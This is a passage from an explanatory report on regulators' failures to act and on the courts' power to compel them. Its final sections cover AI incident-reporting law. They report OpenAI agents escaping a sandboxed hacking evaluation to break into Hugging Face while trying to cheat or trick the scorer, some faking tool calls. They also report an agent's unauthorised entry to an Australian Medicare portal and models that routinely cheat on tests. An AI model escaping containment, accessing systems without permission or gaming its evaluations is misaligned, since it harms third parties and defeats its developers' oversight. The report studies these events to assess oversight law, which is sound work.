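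The two inquiries disagreed most sharply about Morrison. The Royal Commission thought he had been warned that averaging needed new legislation, and should have asked why the warning was missing from the final proposal a month later. He called its findings "wrong" and "unsubstantiated", according to The New Daily (2023). The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that he had relied on his departments to settle the legal question, as ministers handling dozens of proposals normally did. It added that if he had asked, officials would probably have said they now better understood how the scheme complied with the law. This conclusion clears him of dishonesty, but asking would at least have obliged someone to give a written reason.

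Robodebt therefore included deliberate concealment by two officials, an honest mistake about the law by several others, and a failure to tell ministers about legal problems. The Flint inquiries found error and poor communication, but did not settle whether anyone at the MDEQ had knowingly misled the EPA. Concealment and error need different remedies. A threat of punishment might have deterred Wilson, but it would not have helped Halbert, who needed the files.

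### What an admission would have cost

Officials in both cases had given assurances that they would have had to retract if they admitted the problem. By April 2015 the MDEQ could not defend its earlier statement about corrosion control, but it could still avoid admitting a breach by arguing that the rule did not apply. Australian ministers had publicly defended Robodebt. One of them, Stuart Robert, told the Royal Commission that a Cabinet minister has to support government programmes, but the Commission found that he had gone well beyond that.

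The cost of fixing the problem mattered more in Australia than in Flint. Robodebt's budget assumed 866,857 reviews and savings of about A$1 billion. Those savings depended on computers averaging people's income whenever they did not respond, and having staff check each case would have used up much of the money. In Flint, saving money explains the change of water source better than it explains the denials, since the MDEQ would not have paid for the city's corrosion control.

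There is less direct evidence that officials were thinking about legal claims, but they had reason to. The additional A$475 million for Robodebt's victims came after their lawyers reopened the case, using evidence from the Royal Commission about what officials had known. That was more than four times the compensation in the original settlement. A government that admits it knew about a harm may have to pay far more than one that admits only a mistake, so its lawyers have a reason to advise against admitting what it knew.

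### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

Both governments also used legal doubt as a reason for delay. In July 2015 the EPA's regional office agreed to get an opinion from headquarters on whether the rule required Flint to control corrosion. It did not formally ask until 30 September, and headquarters staff later complained that the region had conveyed no sense of urgency. Headquarters answered in November, after the city had gone back to Detroit's water, with a general memo that confirmed the region's reading of the rule but did not specifically address Flint.

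In August 2018, Australia's Social Services department received legal advice from an outside firm, Clayton Utz, that cast serious doubt on averaging. Lawyers Weekly reports that the Royal Commission found the department did not promptly share the advice with Human Services, which might otherwise have consulted the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, much earlier. Human Services did not consult the Solicitor-General until a year later. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averages alone were not a legal basis for a debt, and Human Services then took six weeks to tell Social Services.

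Doubt is a good reason to wait only if waiting risks little harm. To take invented figures, suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that untreated water will do $10 million of damage over the next six months, and that treating it over that period would cost $200,000. The expected damage is $2 million (0.2 × $10 million), ten times the cost of treatment, so they should treat the water while the lawyers argue, even though the treatment will probably prove unnecessary. In Flint, too, waiting risked much more than acting did, because a city can stop adding a chemical but cannot easily repair its pipes. Human Services could likewise have suspended its demands and collected any genuine debts later. It did pause the scheme in January 2017, but to fix operational problems rather than to settle whether the scheme was lawful.

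The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed requiring departments, within three months of receiving draft legal advice, to get a final version or record why they did not need one. It also recommended attaching legal advice to proposals that go to Cabinet, and imposing a legal duty on departments and their staff to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and the Ombudsman.

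A deadline for finishing legal advice does not help if nobody asks for the advice. Christian Porter, the social services minister in early 2017, told the public the scheme was lawful without getting his department's advice on its legal basis. According to The New Daily, the Royal Commission concluded that the department would probably have discovered the scheme was unlawful and ended it if he had promptly asked for that advice.

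## When courts can make a regulator act

If officials never ask whether they are breaking the law, someone else can ask a court. People who received false Robodebt demands had a fairly simple case, because the government had claimed money from them and a judge could cancel the debt. Suing a regulator for doing nothing is harder, because there may be no decision for a judge to examine, and somebody else, such as a factory or a water company, caused the harm. The judge would also have to decide what the regulator should do, and an agency with limited staff may have to neglect other work to obey.

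### Drugs for lethal injections

The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution in Texas and Oklahoma asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from using certain drugs for lethal injections. The FDA had approved the drugs for medical use, but the prisoners argued that nobody had tested them for executions and that untrained staff might cause a slow and painful death. The FDA replied that its authority over executions was unclear and that it would decline to act even if it had authority, because it generally pursued unapproved uses only when they involved a serious danger to public health or blatant fraud.

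Under the Administrative Procedure Act, people harmed by a federal agency's action or failure to act can usually have a court review it, unless the law commits the decision to the agency's discretion. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume this exception covers a refusal to enforce. The ruling reversed, without dissent, an appeals court's order that the FDA "fulfill its statutory function".

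It gave three reasons. An agency has to consider whether it would win a case and whether its staff could do more good elsewhere, and it knows more about both than a judge does. When an agency does nothing, it also isn't using force against anyone's liberty or property, which courts most often protect. Finally, the decision resembles a prosecutor's choice not to charge a suspect, which American courts have long left to the executive.

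Congress can override the presumption by giving an agency instructions that a court can apply. It did so for union elections, where the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a member's complaint and "shall" sue if he finds probable cause of a violation. In 1975 the Supreme Court let a union member challenge the Secretary's refusal to sue. But the food and drug law only "authorized" investigations. It also provided that violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined, which the Court later refused to read as an order to prosecute every violator.

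The Court left open whether judges could review an agency's refusal to act when it rests solely on the agency's belief that it has no jurisdiction, or when the agency has "consciously and expressly adopted" a policy so extreme that it has abandoned its duties. Sunstein (1985), in *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney*, offered several grounds on which courts could still review a failure to enforce. But the exception for extreme policies makes an agency that announces it will ignore a law easier to sue than one that ignores it without saying so.

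Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected the presumption against review, objecting that it would apply even if an agency's claim of limited resources was a sham. He wanted courts to review refusals while deferring to honest choices about resources. He also thought the comparison with prosecutors was weak, because a prosecutor punishes something that has already happened, while a person who complains about an unsafe drug or nuclear plant wants to prevent an injury. The majority answered that agencies may well be too timid, but that Congress should decide whether courts are the right body to correct them.

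### Why "shall" is often not enough

Even a mandatory duty may be too vague for a court to enforce. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) concerned the Bureau of Land Management, which manages almost half the land in Utah. By law, the Bureau "shall" manage certain areas so that they remain suitable for preservation as wilderness. Environmental groups sued the Bureau for letting off-road vehicles damage some of these areas.

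The justices unanimously held that a court can compel only a discrete act that the law requires. The Bureau had to achieve the goal but could choose how, so there was no single act for a judge to order. A general order to obey the law would not have solved the problem, because the judge would have had to keep checking whether the Bureau was managing the land well enough.

The groups also relied on the Bureau's own plan, under which one area "will be monitored and closed if warranted". The Court treated this as a statement of priorities and predicted that agencies would write vaguer plans if judges enforced them. That is probably true, but the ruling means the public usually can't hold a US regulator to its published promises in court.

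A deadline is much easier for courts to enforce. The Court's example was a 1996 law that gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to issue certain rules. A judge could have ordered the Commission to issue them promptly but could not have dictated their content. A duty to rule on every complaint within 90 days would therefore pass the Court's test, but a duty to "keep drinking water safe" probably would not.

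Some laws also allow "citizen suits". Under the Clean Air Act, people can sue the EPA for failing to perform a mandatory duty, and they can sue polluters directly for breaking certain limits. Suing the polluter avoids most of these difficulties, because the judge does not have to order a regulator to act. But the suit requires evidence of a violation, which often comes from the polluter's own monitoring.

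### Who has standing

A plaintiff in a US federal court also needs standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and a court order could remedy. The US Supreme Court's *United States v. Texas* (2023) shows how hard standing can be to establish when the complaint is about enforcement. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to prioritize arresting suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and recent unlawful entrants. Texas and Louisiana cited two statutes under which the department "shall" arrest certain other noncitizens too. A trial court found that the policy cost the states money, for example on prisons and health care.

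Eight of the nine justices ruled against the states. Five of them reasoned that federal courts have traditionally not ordered the government to arrest or prosecute more people, so the states' costs were not an injury that a court could remedy. They noted that all five administrations in the previous 27 years had lacked the resources to arrest everyone the statutes covered. They said the word "shall" does not by itself give anyone the right to enforce a duty to make arrests. Congress might be able to create that right by naming who may sue and authorising judges to order more arrests, but the majority did not decide whether that would be constitutional.

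The majority stressed that it had not decided whether the department was obeying the law. An agency could therefore breach a mandatory duty without any federal court being able to rule on it.

It is unclear how far this reasoning extends beyond arrests and prosecutions. The majority described its decision as narrow, but Justice Neil Gorsuch, who ruled against the states for a different reason, doubted that it was, pointing out that the president's constitutional discretion covers the enforcement of all federal laws, not only those that lead to arrests. If lower courts take the majority's reasoning that far, it could also protect a safety regulator that refuses to order a recall.

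### Refusing to make a rule

American courts are more willing to review an agency's refusal to make a rule. In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), states, cities and campaign groups asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA "shall" set standards for pollutants from cars that in its "judgment" endanger public health or welfare. The agency argued that it had no power to regulate these gases, and that doing so would be unwise even if it had, partly because it might weaken the president's position in climate negotiations.

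The Court ruled against the EPA by five votes to four. It distinguished *Heckler*, reasoning that refusals to make rules are less frequent than refusals to enforce the law, depend more on law than on facts, and come with a public explanation. The Clean Air Act also expressly allowed the challenge. Massachusetts had standing because rising seas were already taking its coastal land, and new rules would reduce the danger somewhat even if they could not stop climate change.

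The EPA could still decline to regulate, but only if it found that the gases did not contribute to climate change or reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide whether they did. Its worries about diplomacy were irrelevant to that question. The Court sent the matter back for a new decision and did not order the EPA to regulate. Under a new president, the agency found in December 2009 that the gases were dangerous. In 2025 it began repealing that finding.

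Agencies can sometimes avoid a duty by never making the finding that would trigger it. *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, examines a 2014 appeals court ruling on potentially dangerous animal drugs. The FDA had proposed in 1977 to withdraw its approval for some uses of antibiotics in animal feed but never held the hearings required before withdrawal. By law it "shall" withdraw approval if it finds, after offering a hearing, that a drug is not shown to be safe. The court held that the FDA had no duty to withdraw approval, because it had never made that formal finding. Ofwat, by contrast, now accepts that section 18 obliges it to look into signs of a breach.

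### The European Union

The European Commission can take a member state to court for breaking EU law, but private parties cannot make it do so. Star Fruit, a Belgian banana trader, complained about French restrictions on banana imports and then sued the Commission for not bringing a case against France. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed the claim in 1989, holding that the Commission has discretion and that individuals therefore have no right to demand that it take a particular position. The Commission often tries to settle such disputes by negotiation, which would be harder if any company could force it to sue. A company in Star Fruit's position can still rely on many EU rules directly in a national court.

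National data-protection authorities have less freedom. In *Land Hessen* (case C-768/21), an employee of a German savings bank had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on. The customer complained to Hesse's data-protection authority. It took no action against the bank, so he asked a court to make it act.

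In September 2024 the Court of Justice held that an authority that has established a breach of the GDPR may, in exceptional cases, decline to impose a fine or other corrective measure. It may do so where a measure is not appropriate, necessary or proportionate, for instance because the firm has already ended the breach and made sure it will not recur. But the authority must investigate complaints with due care, and a national court can fully review its decision.

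This is close to the review Marshall wanted in *Heckler*, but stricter. A complainant can make the authority defend its reasons before a judge, but cannot force it to impose a fine. Such review would have helped in several of the failures described earlier, where officials recorded no reason or relied on a mistaken view of the law.

### Toxic waste in Campania

Human rights law starts from the danger to the victim. The European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) concerned the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"), an area of Campania in southern Italy where people illegally dumped, buried and burned waste on private land for decades. Heri (2025) notes that the practice is commonly associated with organised crime. About 2.9 million people live in the area, and the Court refers to polluted groundwater and increased rates of cancer.

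Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, forbids a state's agents to kill and can also oblige the state to protect people from dangers that private parties create. In a pollution case, the European Court of Human Rights held that this duty to protect applied because the pollution posed a sufficiently serious, genuine, ascertainable and imminent risk. Scientific uncertainty about the pollution's effect on a particular applicant's health did not remove the duty. This matters a great deal in pollution cases, because people can rarely prove that a particular dump caused their cancer.

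The judges found that Italy had known about the pollution for many years and had not dealt with it diligently. It had failed to assess the pollution properly, stop it or inform the public, and it had no systematic, coordinated response. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *In the Land of Fires, Italy has violated the right to life* also lists slow decontamination, weak criminal sanctions and insufficient health screening. According to Francis Taylor Building's *Putting Out Fires* (2025), a note by a group of barristers, this was the court's first finding of an Article 2 violation in an environmental pollution case.

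The court gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to do three things:

- draw up a comprehensive strategy for the area
- set up an independent monitoring mechanism, whose members, as the Supreme Court of Estonia (2025) notes in its digest of the case, must have no ties to state authorities
- create a single public platform for information about the problem

The judgment is dated 30 January 2025, so the deadline cannot fall before the end of January 2027. The measures are much broader than anything a US court could order after *Norton*, but they leave most details to Italy. The court did not order the clean-up of any particular site, and it postponed its decision on compensation for the applicants' suffering.

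The route is also slow and narrow. The applications were filed in 2014, and a ruling took more than ten years. The European Court of Human Rights refused to hear claims from associations suing on behalf of their members, or from individuals living outside the municipalities Italy had officially listed as affected. A government can therefore reduce the number of people able to sue it by listing too few areas. Around 4,700 other applicants have to wait while Italy carries out the measures.

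### Restraint when the law says "must"

Judges who decline to order a regulator to act usually cite limited resources, expertise and democratic control. These are good reasons when the law allows the regulator to act but doesn't require it to. A judge sees only the case in front of her, not the others that need the same staff. If she orders the regulator to act, she may divert staff from people in greater danger to the plaintiff with the best lawyers.

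When the legislature has imposed a duty, the argument from expertise is much weaker. Anyone can see that a deadline has passed, and judges are at least as qualified as regulators to decide what a statute means. The central mistake in the English sewage case was a misreading of the law, and correcting it required no knowledge of sewers.

The principle of democratic control then supports the plaintiff's case, because the agency is overriding elected legislators. The majority in *United States v. Texas* replied that Congress can influence enforcement through budgets and hearings, and voters can do so through elections. But legislators and voters can respond only to inaction they know about, and a lawsuit is one way they find out.

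The argument from limited resources is the strongest. If Congress orders more arrests than it funds, no judge can make it possible for the agency to carry out the order. But that is a better reason to give the agency more time than to refuse to hear the case.

Requiring agencies to give reasons for some decisions would be a reasonable compromise. NHTSA receives too many driver complaints to defend each response in court, but it could defend its responses to the much smaller number of formal petitions that present evidence of a serious danger. A judge could then check whether the agency's reasons were lawful without choosing its priorities.

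At present, what a claimant can obtain depends heavily on the wording of the law:

| Wording | Who may sue | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| US: agency "may" enforce | Normally nobody | Normally nothing |
| US: agency "shall" act by a set date | Someone the delay harms | A decision, but not its content |
| US: agency "shall" achieve a broad goal | Nobody, over general failings | Only discrete acts that the law requires |
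| US: agency "shall" arrest | Nobody, unless Congress can create a right to sue | Normally nothing |
| US: agency "shall" make rules if it judges that there is a danger | Someone the refusal harms | A new decision with lawful reasons |
| EU: Commission "may" take a state to court | No private party | Nothing |
| EU: data-protection authority must handle complaints and remedy breaches | The person who complained | Full review, but no automatic fine |
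| European Convention: state must protect life | People directly at risk, but not associations in the Italian case | Compensation and broad reforms |

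## What frontier AI developers must report, and what was reported in 2026

Many countries have no law that requires developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to tell anyone when a model does harm. California and the European Union do, but two events in 2026 showed how much their laws leave out. Both involved AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks by themselves. In June, an agent belonging to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, got into an Australian government portal for data on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download.

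OpenAI disclosed its part in both events, although probably no law required it to. This makes silence from other developers hard to interpret. A developer that doesn't disclose an incident may be breaking the law, or the incident may fall outside the legal definition or have happened where no law requires reporting.

### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES):

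1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) without permission, and a death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a death or bodily injury results.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

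A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. CalMatters, a California news organisation, reports that critics complain this definition leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental harm.

The law, as published in the online legal database Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES only has to give the date, a brief description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters. By comparison, NHTSA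 can seek about $139 million from a carmaker for a related series of violations.

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, according to Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a duty tied to risk assessments can give companies a reason to skip the assessments or do them less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for them.

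Arnold and Llerena note that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law. An event outside California's definition will therefore fall outside theirs too.

No general federal law appears to impose a similar duty. SB 53 allows for one by letting Cal OES designate federal reporting rules that are at least equivalent to California's. A developer could then comply with the federal rules instead, and breaking them would count as a breach of SB 53. But the federal rules would not have to require a report to California, so the state could receive fewer reports than it does now.

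### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act has two main reporting duties, which start on different dates. The one already in force covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" or face a fine. A serious incident is broadly one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

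When a reporting duty has no deadline, a provider that has waited three weeks cannot be sure whether it is in breach, though a court could still find that a delay of several months was undue. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in objecting that there is no point at which anyone can breach such a duty. A voluntary code of practice sets staged deadlines for the companies that sign it.

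The other duty, in Article 73, covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in education and the courts. Its fixed deadlines make it much easier to enforce. But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Although Schwab and colleagues count Article 73 as in force, it will have little to apply to until then. The delay at least gives the Commission time to improve its draft guidelines on the article. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, criticises the draft for giving users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report incidents themselves.

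### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and 19 countries that have to govern models built elsewhere, including Britain, India, Japan, Brazil and Australia. They checked whether each rule on reporting serious incidents specified who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due and what happens to those who don't report.

As of 30 July 2026, the researchers had found 27 reporting provisions, 19 of which stated no consequence for failing to report. Only three gave both a deadline and a consequence. Two were in EU law, and the third was a Brazilian rule about the courts' own use of generative AI. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no reporting provision of their own. South Korea has a binding AI law that covers powerful models, but the only reporting rule the researchers found there was in voluntary guidance for financial companies.

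The figure of 19 includes guidance and strategy documents, which rarely carry penalties, as well as statutes, so it makes the rules look a little worse than they are. Penalties are also sometimes left out deliberately. India, for example, plans a national database of AI incidents that separates reporting from punishment, much as US aviation does for pilots. The study's more worrying finding is that, outside the EU, no provider of a general-purpose model in these jurisdictions currently has a binding duty to report a serious incident.

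None of the 20 has a binding duty to report near misses either. The EU's code of practice defines near misses but lets providers decide which are important enough to report to the AI Office. Under the Korean guidance, companies should report when an incident "may occur", whether or not they consider it important, but the guidance is voluntary.

The duties in the study also leave a gap that better deadlines would not fix. Each requires an organisation to report only on what it controls, and no authority has the job of combining the reports. If models from four developers had the same fault, each developer could correctly report its own minor problem without anyone noticing the larger problem.

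The study excludes the United States and China, but Chinese rules require some reports. According to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), generative AI providers that detect illegal content or misuse must "promptly" stop it, correct the problem and inform the authorities. Those rules mostly concern what people do with a model, so they may be a poor fit for an agent that misbehaves without a user's encouragement.

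### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. The agents got online and, between 10 and 12 July, broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the attack. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and that investigators disagree about their motives. Hugging Face thinks the agents wanted to cheat by finding the test answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that most were curious about how the test was scored and hoped to trick the scorer.

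Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. But one of its teams had seen agents behaving problematically in late May, and the company had not responded adequately. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the law required a report and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after the company's announcement.

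Arnold and Llerena concluded soon afterwards that it arguably did not. Three of the four kinds of incident are easy to rule out. Nobody died or was physically injured, so the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control do not apply, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents. The financial damage was limited, so no catastrophic risk materialised.

Deception is harder to rule out. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used what they had stolen to try to complete its test. They may have been deceiving OpenAI, or they may have tried every available method without hiding anything. METR later reported that agents experimented with faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, which makes deception somewhat more plausible. But an agent that tries to fool an automatic scorer is not clearly subverting its developer's controls. OpenAI had also run the test without the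 monitors that read agents' reasoning, so there was less monitoring for the agents to subvert. If a court read the definition this way, a developer that monitored its models less would have fewer incidents to report.

The exemption for evaluations probably does not cover OpenAI, because it applies only to tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. This test was designed to measure hacking skills in a controlled environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena know, nobody had planned for an attack on a real company.

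The hardest condition to meet is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the harm it could do, and that this intrusion fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. It is reasonable to reply that SB 53 was written with cyberattacks and loss of control in mind, and that agents which break into a company unaided are good evidence that a worse attack is possible. Even so, OpenAI would have had a respectable legal case for not reporting the intrusion.

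It is also unclear whether the EU's reporting duty applied. The AI Act covers models put on the EU market, and OpenAI had not released the internal model behind most of the intrusion. The duty would apply only if the damage counted as serious harm to property or met another part of the definition.

In practice, the developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies, as employers are under New York City's hiring law. California asks the developer to explain on its form why the incident qualifies, which gives an unsure developer an easy reason not to fill it in.

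### How narrow the definition should be

Lemieux and Abouzeid examined 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026, including several at Anthropic. In most of them, an AI agent had exceeded its instructions, invented data or accessed a system without permission. They argue that nearly all the incidents appear to fall outside California's definition of a reportable incident.

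They quote only the provision on deception and leave a firm answer to a separate legal analysis. Still, they seem to be right, because none of the incidents they describe appears to have caused a physical injury, and that rules out most of the other provisions. Their sample cannot show what share of all AI incidents the law misses, because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. Many of those disclosures were voluntary, and companies differ greatly in how much they volunteer. CalMatters reports that only three of 13 companies in a recent Stanford study regularly reported incidents.

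There is a good case for a narrow definition. Very broad criteria can bury the important reports, as Bommasani and colleagues warned in their report for California's governor. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and if developers had to report every attempt, Cal OES would receive far more reports than it could use. Developers might also stop running tests that tempt models to misbehave if each instance of misbehavior created paperwork and legal risk.

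Arnold and Llerena answer that a definition can be broad if the report is short, and California requires little more than a date and a summary. Lawmakers could save the narrow categories for reports that take substantial work. They also object that a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceiving it, or how much the risk has increased, until someone investigates. A report should help to start that investigation, but SB 53 makes the duty to report depend on what the investigation finds.

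They would have developers report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or show that a safety measure has failed. Developers could submit most of these reports periodically and would have to report only the most severe incidents immediately. An agency could adjust the categories as it learned more.

This would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, but "unexpected" is nearly as hard to define as "deceptive". A developer could sincerely say it had expected its agents to try something similar. A trigger based on what the agent did would be easier to apply. For example, the law could require a report whenever a model gains access to someone else's computer system without permission. That would cover both the Hugging Face and the Medicare events without requiring anyone to judge a model's motives. It would miss other kinds of misbehaviour,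 so it could only supplement the existing categories.

More than 120 organisations, including the chipmaker Nvidia, have proposed a voluntary alternative in which participants would disclose certain incidents involving AI agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026). Its common format would be useful, but a company that expects embarrassing incidents can choose not to take part.

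### The Medicare portal

Australia did not require AI developers to test their systems. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public health spending gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news report, says the agent accessed three government websites in total and opened private files containing general Medicare data. OpenAI has said that the access was unintentional and that it found no evidence the agent had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor".

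OpenAI learned of the access in August, according to *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a report by the Czech public broadcaster ČT24 that draws on Reuters. OpenAI told the Australian government in September, through what Head Topics describes as a low-level public email inbox. About a week before that, the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the incident at the time.

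In October OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting such incidents was voluntary, and that they would welcome a duty to report them. CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* says Australia's duties to report cyberattacks apply to certain operators of critical infrastructure. Those duties are meant for organisations that suffer an attack, and the Australian government could not report an intrusion it did not know about.

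SB 53 probably did not require a report either. Its reporting section is not limited to events in California, but nobody was hurt and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. The police did not investigate. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and saw no need for further action. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

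OpenAI therefore volunteered information that Australia might never have discovered, which the simple formula for self-reporting would not predict. The company was already under intense scrutiny because of the Hugging Face intrusion, so it may have thought concealment was riskier than usual. Outside researchers have also found traces in public records of similar attempts by AI agents, including one against an Australian health agency.

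A reporting deadline might not have made much difference. If OpenAI discovered the access on the last day of August, California's 15-day limit would have required a report by 15 September. If it discovered the access earlier that month, the limit could have brought the news forward by a few weeks. But OpenAI didn't know about the access for at least a month, and perhaps nearly three. A deadline that starts on discovery doesn't shorten that delay, and it lets a developer with poor monitoring report later than one that watches its agents closely.

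The delay is probably not unusual. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two other incidents, and that Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of four incidents. OpenAI has said that its review of past agent activity will take months, and it has been notifying dozens of third parties. A reporting law would work better if it also set a minimum standard for monitoring. It could also adopt NHTSA's broad definition of "notice", so that the reporting deadline would run from a warning by an outsider.

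### Australia's plan for mandatory reports

The Australian government was already considering mandatory reporting when the incident became public, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). It ordered a rapid review and accepted all of the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the recommendation to the Australian government was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". News reports such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) nevertheless presented mandatory reporting as settled. Ministers went further than the recommendation when they announced their response. Information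 Age reports that a new regulator would be able to penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents.

None of this is law yet. The government expects to give details by the end of 2026 and introduce a bill in 2027, and it has not said how quickly companies will have to report incidents. The most important detail may be how the law defines "misaligned behaviour". If the definition includes a model disobeying its developer without hurting anyone, the law will cover many incidents that California's does not, including near misses. But if models often cheat on tests, the law will need a threshold to keep the number of reports manageable.

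Head Topics also reports that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. Kaplow and Shavell's model supports this discount. It would matter more in Australia than in California because the Australian government is also considering new crimes, including an offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to prevent their models' harmful conduct. A company's own report could be the best evidence against it, so protection from regulatory fines alone might not persuade its lawyers to let it report.

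The government has not published the review's findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the reviewers explained the three months between the incident and the notification, or whether the recommendations address the cause.

### What confidential reports can show

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so a lack of published reports does not show that developers filed none. Nobody outside government and OpenAI can tell whether the company reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the state. Its lawyers may have decided that the intrusion did not meet the law's definition of a reportable incident, or the company may have filed a report anyway to be safe.

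Cal OES and the state's attorney general may pass reports to legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters notes that legislators may receive redacted versions. Arnold and Llerena explain that the EU's confidentiality rules let the Commission share information with countries outside the EU that sign a confidentiality agreement. They would like governments to use such agreements and to let outside experts see more information, because much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion came from people working from public facts.

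California's first official summary is due on 1 January 2027. The state's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no summary filed as of August 2026, as expected before the due date. The law requires the summary to be anonymous and aggregated, and Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

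The total number of reported incidents will need careful interpretation. A total of zero could mean that no qualifying incident happened, that developers read the definition narrowly, or that they failed to discover or report one. A total of five would not show whether the Hugging Face intrusion was included, and it might count events that developers reported out of caution when the law did not require it.

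A count of incidents is much more informative when readers know how many cases were examined. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested two companies' agents in July 2026, it reported 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 test runs. The tests were deliberately permissive, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use, but another team could repeat them to see whether the rate had changed. California cannot calculate such a rate from incident reports alone.

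There are good reasons to keep some details secret. A report may describe an unfixed security hole, and a developer may write more frankly if its competitors cannot read the report. But these reasons apply much less to the number of reports of each kind of incident, or to the number of reports that Cal OES judged to meet the legal definition. SB 53 does not expressly require the summary to include either figure, but it allows both.

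## Whether frontier AI authorities are likely to enforce

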